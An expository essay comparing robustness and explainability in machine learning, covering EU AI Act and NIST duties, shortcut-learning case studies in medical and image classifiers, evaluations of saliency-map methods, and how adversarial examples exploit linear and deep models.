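*Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the two properties "largely intertwined", because engineers ordinarily make a system reliable by understanding its mechanisms.

One of their examples is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators reconstructed what the software had predicted in the seconds before the crash. It had classified the pedestrian alternately as a vehicle and as an unknown static object, then as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact. It didn't place the bicycle in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The investigators also observed that the designers had not allowed for people who cross the road away from a crossing. The log of predictions doesn't show why the network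 classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, but the observation about the design gave engineers something to fix, though too late to prevent the accident.

The methods that Hamon and colleagues list for making models more reliable don't depend on explanations. Engineers can clean the training data, train the model against known attacks, test it on altered data, or prove mathematically that small changes to the input won't change its answer. For example, a tester can modify known malicious files in ways that keep them malicious and check whether a malware detector still flags them, without knowing why it flags any of them.

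Explanations can help testers choose robustness tests. Hamon and colleagues say that explaining a model as a whole includes describing the data it suits, such as data on men between 50 and 80. A tester needs the same description to decide which changes the model should withstand. Hamon and colleagues therefore include explainability, along with performance on unusual cases, in their proposal for certifying robustness. They also warn that most explanation methods are themselves statistical tools and can be wrong.

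Explainability and robustness came to the Joint Research Centre from different branches of European law. Data-protection law gives people rights over automated decisions about them, including the right to contest a decision, which is hard to do without an explanation. Robustness came mainly from cybersecurity, where the worry is that an attacker might manipulate a system or that the system might fail on its own. Hamon and colleagues treat both as parts of trustworthy AI, following a European Commission expert group. That group's seven requirements include "technical robustness and safety" and, separately, transparency, which covers explainability.

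### Separate entries in the American framework

The US government's standards institute, NIST, also treats explainability and robustness as separate properties. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary risk framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is "valid and reliable", which includes robustness, a system's ability to maintain its "level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Another is "explainable and interpretable". NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of its purpose.

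According to NIST, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. For the pneumonia classifier, the "how" might be an account of the network's computation, and the "why" might be that it found a hazy patch, which a radiologist would recognise as a sign of disease. Most of the language-technology practitioners in the interviews discussed earlier used "explainability" and "interpretability" the other way round. A company that promises an "explainable" system could therefore mean that it can show how the system makes decisions, or why.

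NIST connects explainability with the other characteristics because engineers can debug and monitor explainable systems more easily. It notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or insecure, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or secure. Sampled tests can miss backdoors, which supports this view, although well-chosen inputs can expose some of them.

NIST is revising the framework, so the definitions of 2023 may change.

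### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns both concerns into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product already regulated by other laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or because it helps to make such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as judging whether someone should get credit. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. For the pneumonia classifier, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

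*Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include the level of robustness established by tests and any foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The instructions therefore cover both properties, but as separate items, and a good result for one can't replace the other.

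The European Commission's edition of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans. A fragile network might therefore be acceptable inside a system that recognises images from an unfamiliar scanner and passes them to a radiologist.

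Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and cases where other EU law already provides the right.

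| Article | Who owes what | Evidence that would satisfy it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider owes the deployer an interpretable system and clear instructions | A usable system, with correct and complete instructions that include test results | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 15 | The provider must build a system that is robust enough for its purpose | Tests under stated changes, and working safeguards | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
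| Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation | A clear account of that one decision | 2 August 2026 |

A bank that refuses someone a loan on the basis of a credit model could meet its duty under Article 86 by explaining truthfully that the model's score decided the outcome and that low income was the main reason for the score. That explanation would still be true if the model were about to fail in the next recession. A test report showing that the model works well in six countries, meanwhile, would not explain the refusal to the applicant.

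If the classifier that misread the patient's X-ray is high-risk only because it is a medical device, it falls under Annex I, and the law requires it to be robust. But Article 86 doesn't apply, so the patient has no right to an explanation under that article.

The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026. It postpones the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that providers need are late. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86, which falls under the Act's general start date. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can use the right before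 then.

#### What counts as robust enough

The Act doesn't define robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 also uses the term differently from machine-learning researchers, who apply it to resistance to both accidents and attacks. In the Act, robustness covers problems with unintentional causes, while deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, come under cybersecurity. For the hospital, a new scanner would raise a robustness problem, while a malicious change to the pixels would raise a cybersecurity problem. NIST makes a similar division by placing adversarial examples under "secure and resilient".

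The division causes problems within EU law. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones, yet a certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues raise three further problems. The AI Act's duties apply to whole systems, while most research evaluates models. The Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. It also doesn't say how measures of robustness should account for accuracy, which can change which model counts as more robust. For example, ResNet-50 had a lower error rate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rose slightly more from clean images to corrupted ones.

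Tamponi and colleagues make a related complaint, that Article 15 sets no metrics or thresholds. They attribute this to writing one law for every kind of AI and leaving the detail to technical standards. As of November 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a general overview for neural networks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under "any circumstances", which no real classifier could do. Tamponi and colleagues propose shared principles for all systems and separate standards for each field. A medical standard could then name the changes that matter for CT scans, such as the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose.

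Such standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers how providers manage quality. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

Article 86 is no more precise than Article 15. It doesn't define "clear and meaningful" or include a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A bank could give an applicant a plausible reason that had little to do with the score, and the applicant would have no easy way to find out.

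### Are both demands for invariance?

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason for the grouping. They argue that the main goals of trustworthy AI all require invariance, meaning that a model's behaviour stays stable under some set of changes. Fairness requires stability when a protected attribute such as sex changes, and privacy requires it when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.

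For robustness, the changes are differences between environments, such as hospitals, and the model's loss must stay within a set limit even in the worst environment. For explainability, Binkyte and colleagues divide changes to the input into relevant and irrelevant ones. An irrelevant change $t$ should leave the output unchanged, $f(t(x)) = f(x)$, while a relevant change should alter it in a "predictable and meaningful" way. For example, a pneumonia classifier should ignore the marker in the corner of the X-ray and respond to the hazy patch.

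Under these definitions, one fault can damage both properties. A classifier that relies on the marker responds to an irrelevant change and loses accuracy at hospitals that use the marker differently. Binkyte and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to avoid such faults. If developers know which features merely accompany the outcome rather than influence it, they can make the model ignore them.

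#### The readmission simulation

To illustrate this, they simulated 6,000 patients and predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. Each record included the patient's age group, laboratory result, type of insurance and hospital. It also contained an artefact, such as a trace of the imaging equipment, that varied between hospitals but had no effect on readmission. The researchers wrote the equations that generated the data, so they knew the effect of every feature. They treated the laboratory result and the hospital as legitimate grounds for a prediction, and age and insurance as unfair ones.

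They compared five methods, two of which used causal knowledge. The explicit causal model received only the laboratory result and the hospital. The partly causal method had less information about the causal structure, but it was trained on altered insurance data and on several hospitals, to improve results at the hospital where it performed worst. The explicit model ranked first for accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, while the partly causal method ranked first for robustness, which they measured at a hospital not in the training data. The partly causal method had the advantage of training on four extra artificial hospitals.

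The explainability score was the share of variation in the predictions that remained after the researchers fixed insurance $Z$ and the artefact $X_2$ at their averages:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\ \text{with } Z \text{ and } X_2 \text{ fixed}\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)}.$$

The explicit causal model never receives $Z$ or $X_2$, so fixing them changes nothing and its score must be 1. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that this score is trivial and that a sound evaluation would need studies with people. A network with a million weights would also score 1 if it used only the laboratory result and the hospital, however hard it was to understand. The simulation therefore gives no evidence that explainability and robustness improve together. It also covers only one invented set of equations with one set of coefficients.

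#### Responding correctly without an explanation

The definition of explainability has the same weakness as the score. It measures whether a model relies on the right features, and a model can respond only to relevant changes without anyone knowing why it does. The opaque network that detects the hazy patch ignores the marker and changes its answer when the patch appears or disappears, so it counts as explainable even though its engineers can't work out what it detects. A patient could completely understand the one-line rule on the marker, but the rule fails the definition because it responds to something irrelevant.

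The word "predictable" could be used to defend the definition, because people who can predict how the network will respond to each relevant change already have a useful explanation of its behaviour. That defence is fair, but it adds a condition about what people know, which no property of the function $f$ can guarantee. If two hospitals ran the same network, it would be equally robust at both, even if only one had engineers who had mapped its responses.

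Binkyte and colleagues also cite a 2024 theoretical result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent that is robust across environments must have learned a causal model of its world, under certain conditions. If so, robust systems contain something worth explaining, but people would still have to find the causal model in the agent's weights and learn to read it.

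## Which failures does an explanation catch that robustness testing misses?

An explanation can reveal that a model reaches right answers through a faulty shortcut, even when every available test set has the flaw that makes the shortcut work. A robustness test compares outputs with correct labels, so it finds this fault only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer somewhere in the test data. In the X-ray example, the marker rule scores 100% on images from the training hospital, however many are tested, but a faithful saliency map for one of those images would highlight the marker.

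An explanation of an ordinary prediction can show a shortcut, because the shortcut varies across ordinary images and the model responds to it there. Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that answered sums correctly by picking up signals unrelated to arithmetic. The dormant features of the separation theorem are a harder case. They never vary in the test data, so an explanation can miss them too.

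### The horse classifier

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that computes statistics from small patches of an image and feeds them to a linear model. The other was a deep network. Both scored photographs for 20 kinds of object. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, measured how well those scores ranked photographs that contain the object above those that don't. Over all 20 classes, the network scored 72.12 and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99. For horses, the two were almost level, at 81.60 and 80.45.

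The researchers then explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides a unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. Every pixel ends up with a relevance score $R_p$, and the scores add up to the output:

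$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

The relevance fell mainly on the horse and rider for the network, but was concentrated on a copyright tag in the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, in both the training and test sets, so detecting it raised the classifier's benchmark score.

Editing the images confirmed what the maps suggested. The older classifier stopped detecting a horse in a horse photograph when the researchers removed the tag, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car when they added the tag. The network gave the same answer for the horse photograph with or without the tag. Anyone could have run these simple robustness tests on the benchmark years earlier, but nobody had a reason to because the tag had gone unnoticed.

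Inspecting relevance maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also built Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every image, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. A person then works out what the maps in each group have in common. The horse photographs formed four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two it used the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

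SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already checked maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

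### COVID-19: an external test shows the drop

An external test can show that a model has a fault without identifying it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of classifier that several groups had published early in the pandemic. Their 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from an online collection of images from scientific articles and websites, while their 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as cropping or patient posture, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

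The network performed well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, in case the network was too flexible. They then relabelled the Spanish images so that only those with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, since an infected patient can have clear lungs. The gap remained in both cases.

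Saliency maps suggested a cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the collections. They also highlighted arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart. The researchers then trained a generative network to make X-rays from one collection resemble those from the other. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the borders.

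To check the maps, they swapped the side markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient (a log-odds change of $-5.63$) and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one ($+13.85$). Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

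A different external test might have shown no sign of the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets, so a model that used position could keep part of its accuracy in Valencia without detecting any disease. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam also worked well at new hospitals, so these features are possible shortcuts too. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. The exact share is uncertain because the experiments show that such features can help a classifier but don't measure how much each one contributed.

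### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has learned from a very large dataset without labels for any particular task. They feed the model's representation of each image (the numbers it computes for that image) into their own small classifier. A shortcut in the representation can then affect every classifier that uses it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They used 2,597 X-rays from an American archive and 535 from the online collection mentioned above. The classifier's overall accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the archive correctly. On the online collection, its average accuracy was 75.2%, and it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected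 patients.

A version of LRP explained the representation by tracing the similarity between two images to pairs of features, one from each image. For pairs of infected patients, the similarity came from written annotations on both X-rays. Comparing accuracy by source also reveals a problem here, but only if the tester has a record of where each image came from. The explanation didn't require that record or a particular diagnosis to test.

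Kauffmann and colleagues also used explanations to choose a robustness test. They studied a simple detector of factory defects that compares a new image $x$ with images $u_j$ of sound products:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \|x - u_j\|^2.$$

The softmin is a smooth version of the minimum, so the score is roughly the squared distance to the most similar defect-free product. A high score suggests a defect. The detector did surprisingly well on five of the benchmark's 15 product types. Most of the relevance fell on real defects, but some fell on the background. To find out why, the researchers split each image into coarse and fine patterns and attributed the score to those too. The relevance on the background came mostly from the finest patterns, which were irrelevant to the defects.

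They therefore switched the image-resizing software to a better method, which smooths out very fine patterns. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although image quality had improved. A tester looking for harmful changes might not have thought to test an improvement, but an ordinary blur test also removes fine detail and might have exposed the weakness.

The effect was smaller in general-purpose models. CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images, recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph. When the researchers put the logo on every truck image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every anomaly detector it examined relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases.

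### A pattern that holds at every hospital

The best-known medical example involves no change in the patients or their records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor. A neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, reached 0.77.

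The project also trained a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate below that of other patients. The records therefore showed

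$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}),$$

whereas the decision to treat someone at home depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}).$$

Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients die. Among those who also have asthma, 5% die under usual care, but 25% would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients is correct on the held-out records and at every other hospital that treats asthma the same way, so a worst-case test over those hospitals finds no error. The prediction becomes false only when a hospital relies on it to withhold the usual care and send asthma patients home, where 25% of them would die.

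The team decided against using the neural network. It had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the asthma pattern, and it might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that assigns a separate function to each feature and to some pairs of features:

$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

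On records of 14,199 patients, this model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods tested. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but now it was a separate term that a doctor could read and an engineer could remove. A doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma still had to recognize that the term was dangerous, because the explanation didn't show this.

#### Proxies for a protected trait

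Some faults never make a model unstable, even after deployment. Suppose a bank's credit model relies on applicants' postcodes, which correlate strongly with race in that country. The model might remain equally accurate next year, in other cities and when applicants make typing errors. Changing an applicant's recorded race would not change the model's output either, because race is not an input.

Where the law gives applicants a right to an explanation, one that names the postcode as the main reason for a refusal gives them something specific to challenge. To prove that the postcode acts as a proxy for race, someone also has to compare the model's decisions with data on race.

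In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used that kind of comparison to find one of the best-documented proxies. They studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted future health costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers compared its scores with the health of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the cutoff score for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

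The cause was the developers' choice of cost as the target. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so cost understated their need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. To find the fault, they needed a measure of health that didn't depend on spending, and they used neither an explanation tool nor a robustness test. A feature attribution would probably have shown that the score depended on past costs and diagnoses, which are sensible inputs for predicting costs.

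### Does someone have to suspect the shortcut first?

The right test would have exposed most of these faults. A tester could have cropped the corners of the horse photographs, or calculated accuracy separately for each source of X-rays. But it is hard to know which of the many possible tests to run.

One approach is to check a dataset for each shortcut on a list. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. These networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can only find shortcuts that are on the list.

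Explanations appear to avoid this limitation, since Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to find a tag nobody had suspected. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that success was typical.

#### An experiment with planted shortcuts

They used X-rays of hands, labelled by bone age, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs, labelled by breed. In each experiment they added an artefact to the training images of one class $j$. The artefact was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then confirmed that the trained model relied on it by calculating

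$$P\big(f(x\ \text{with the artefact}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

the probability that adding the artefact to an image moves the model's answer to class $j$. They called a model "spurious" if this probability was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

The experiment covered three types of explanation. Feature attribution produces saliency maps. Concept activation measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

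For the saliency maps, they measured how similar two maps look on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on the hand X-rays, with four attribution methods:

| Comparison | What a high value means | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | The map reveals a tag that the user already suspects | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
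| Spurious and normal models' maps of untagged images | The user gets no warning | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | False alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps revealed a known tag reasonably well, but they also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. On the dog photographs, these false-alarm values rose to between 0.73 and 0.81. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

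Adebayo and colleagues read the middle row as evidence that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag. The Guided Backprop result clearly supports this. The other three methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But someone auditing a single model has no normal version to compare it with, so this difference would give them little warning.

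Concept activation produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. Training point ranking could also reveal a known artefact if the user chose an image containing it.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ranged from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some participants about the possible artefacts and left the others uninformed. The median answers were:

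| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Spurious model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with concept activation rejected the spurious model. Uninformed participants lowered their median answer for the spurious model from 4 to 3 with each of the three explanation methods. With training point ranking, they also gave the normal model a 3, so they had become more cautious without telling the two models apart.

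These results are compatible with the discovery of the copyright tag, because the middle row of the first table assumes the user sees only images without the artefact, whereas a fifth of the horse photographs contained the tag. The false alarms are a more serious problem for anyone who relies on saliency maps, because a highlighted tag doesn't prove the model uses it. Both Lapuschkin and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues guarded against this by editing the images and measuring how the output changed.

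#### The information is there, but people may not see it

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They found that saliency maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for a known artefact, where a perfect explanation scores 1. A user of that measure could mistake a useless method for an excellent one. The measures for the three families also have different units, so their values aren't comparable.

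The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the human user with a second classifier, which takes one explanation and classifies the explained model as spurious or clean. The score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The experiment used 100 spurious and 100 clean models for each artefact, all trained on pictures of simple shapes. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested on explanations from the other 30.

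Saliency maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the artefact, and influential training examples scored between 0.80 and 0.89. The maps were informative even for images of the affected class that lacked the artefact, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a shortcut in a form people can't see.

This answers part of the objection. The second classifier was trained on 70 models with the same artefact, while an auditor who doesn't know the artefact has no such examples. The experiment therefore shows that a program can recognise a familiar shortcut from explanations alone, but not that a person or a program can recognise a new one. Auditors who search language models for hidden objectives face a similar difficulty.

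#### A reproducibility study from 2026

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy and several methods for correcting shortcuts when data are scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the versions with the strongest correlation, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images. One such dataset contained microscope images of healthy and cancerous breast tissue from two hospitals whose samples differed slightly in colour. The uncorrected model scored 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on a test set in which colour no longer predicted cancer.

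SpRAy reliably found the shortcut only in synthetic pictures of squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In the breast tissue images, it picked out a few with a black bar across them, which happened to appear in only one class, but missed the shortcut, a difference in colour. In a classifier of blond hair, the shortcut was the person's sex, the only protected trait in the study. SpRAy missed it and grouped the photographs by background colour.

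Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers examined plots of the maps and picked out groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have gotten the same results. The task was probably harder because there were often only ten images of each combination that broke the pattern.

Counterfactual explanations did better, perhaps because the expert had an easier question to answer. In one experiment, a smile classifier had learned to use a watermark that was usually more opaque on smiling faces. The correction method alters a photograph slightly until the classifier's prediction changes. An expert, who doesn't need to suspect the watermark, then judges whether the person is now smiling. If the watermark has changed but the mouth hasn't, the expert says no, and the altered photograph is added to the training data with its original label.

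This method gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine experiments. It raised the average from 51.3% to 79.6% for the smiling faces and from 55.3% to 78.7% for the breast tissue. But it didn't improve the average on a second version of the breast-tissue data, while a method that doesn't use explanations raised it from 75.4% to 81.8%. The "expert" in these experiments was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. A person could easily do the same job for smiles, but medical images would require a specialist who could judge thousands of altered images correctly.

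### Can validation replace explanation in medicine?

Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, cites aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium, whose mechanism is still uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and London argues that verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining how. People may also mistake the associations in a readable model for causes.

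Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, mainly because the explanation tools are weak. Like Rudin, they object that a saliency map doesn't show what the network used in the area it highlights, so a doctor has to guess whether the network's reason was sensible. They recommend thorough validation, both on the developers' data and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model's overall behaviour.

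Rudin concludes instead that developers should build models that don't need post hoc explanations. She mentions a network that responded to the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. In her view, the developers would have noticed this earlier with an interpretable model, or even with an explanation of the opaque one.

These authors all want validation, and none thinks a saliency map justifies a diagnosis. They disagree about how much accuracy a hospital must give up for a readable model, and about how well validation can represent the conditions in which the hospital will use the model.

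The evidence on accuracy depends on the kind of data. Caruana and colleagues lost almost no accuracy by using a readable model on the pneumonia records, which supports Rudin. But neither that result nor her three-rule list for predicting rearrest shows whether a readable model would be as accurate on X-rays, where the input is a grid of pixels and nobody can list a few meaningful features in advance.

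What validation can catch depends on the kind of test. DeGrave and colleagues showed that testing at another hospital can leave shortcuts undetected, and they call explanation a prerequisite for clinical use. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found are a reason not to accept a saliency map as that explanation without further tests. London's comparison with drugs relies on a stronger test than one on stored records, because researchers in a drug trial give patients the treatment and observe the results, whereas a test on stored records leaves everyone's care unchanged. The asthma pattern would pass a test on stored records. Reading the rule exposed the pattern before any patient was at risk. A trial in which the model decided whom to treat at home could also expose it, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home without intensive care.

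## Which failures does robustness testing catch that an explanation misses?

A person can read every rule in a model and still miss a serious weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this with linear models, which are among the easiest to read.

### A weakness in plain view

Suppose a linear classifier reads X-rays of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, adds up the results to get a score, and reports pneumonia if the score is above zero. The list of weights is a complete explanation of the model.

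Now someone darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.$$

An X-ray that scored 0.8 now scores $-0.2$, so the classifier calls a sick patient healthy. The same method works on every image with a score between 0 and 1, although no pixel changes by more than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. In general, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the change per pixel, $m$ the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixels. A barely visible change to an image with many pixels can therefore shift the score a great deal.

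Random noise is far less harmful. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundred times less. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 has no effect if half the weights are positive. To find the weakness, a tester has to choose the direction of each pixel's change.

Someone reading the weights would see 10,000 numbers of equal size, none of which looks dangerous. A feature attribution would give each pixel a score of at most 0.01. The danger lies in the total, which the reader has to work out. A formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) implies that the smallest change per pixel that brings a score $s$ down to zero is

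$$\frac{|s|}{\sum_i |w_i|} = \frac{0.8}{100} = 0.008.$$

This takes one line, but anyone who does it is already checking robustness.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness in a real linear model, which misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction that increased the model's error, the error rate rose to 99%. People could still read the digits, because nearly every pixel in the originals was either black or white. The researchers also printed the model's weights and the pattern they had added to the digits as images, and the pattern had no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

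### Attacks on deep networks

The same method works on deep networks, if the attacker treats the network as roughly linear around each image. The gradient of the loss then takes the place of the weights, and the perturbation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

With the same limit of a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with random noise of that size still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, so training on random noise gave little protection against deliberately chosen changes.

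Some saliency maps also use gradients, but they highlight the few pixels with the largest gradients. An attack adds up small effects from all the pixels, including those that look blank on the map.

Researchers still disagree about why these attacks succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed their success to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave in a strongly non-linear way even within a small perturbation, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Testers could measure the failure without resolving this disagreement.

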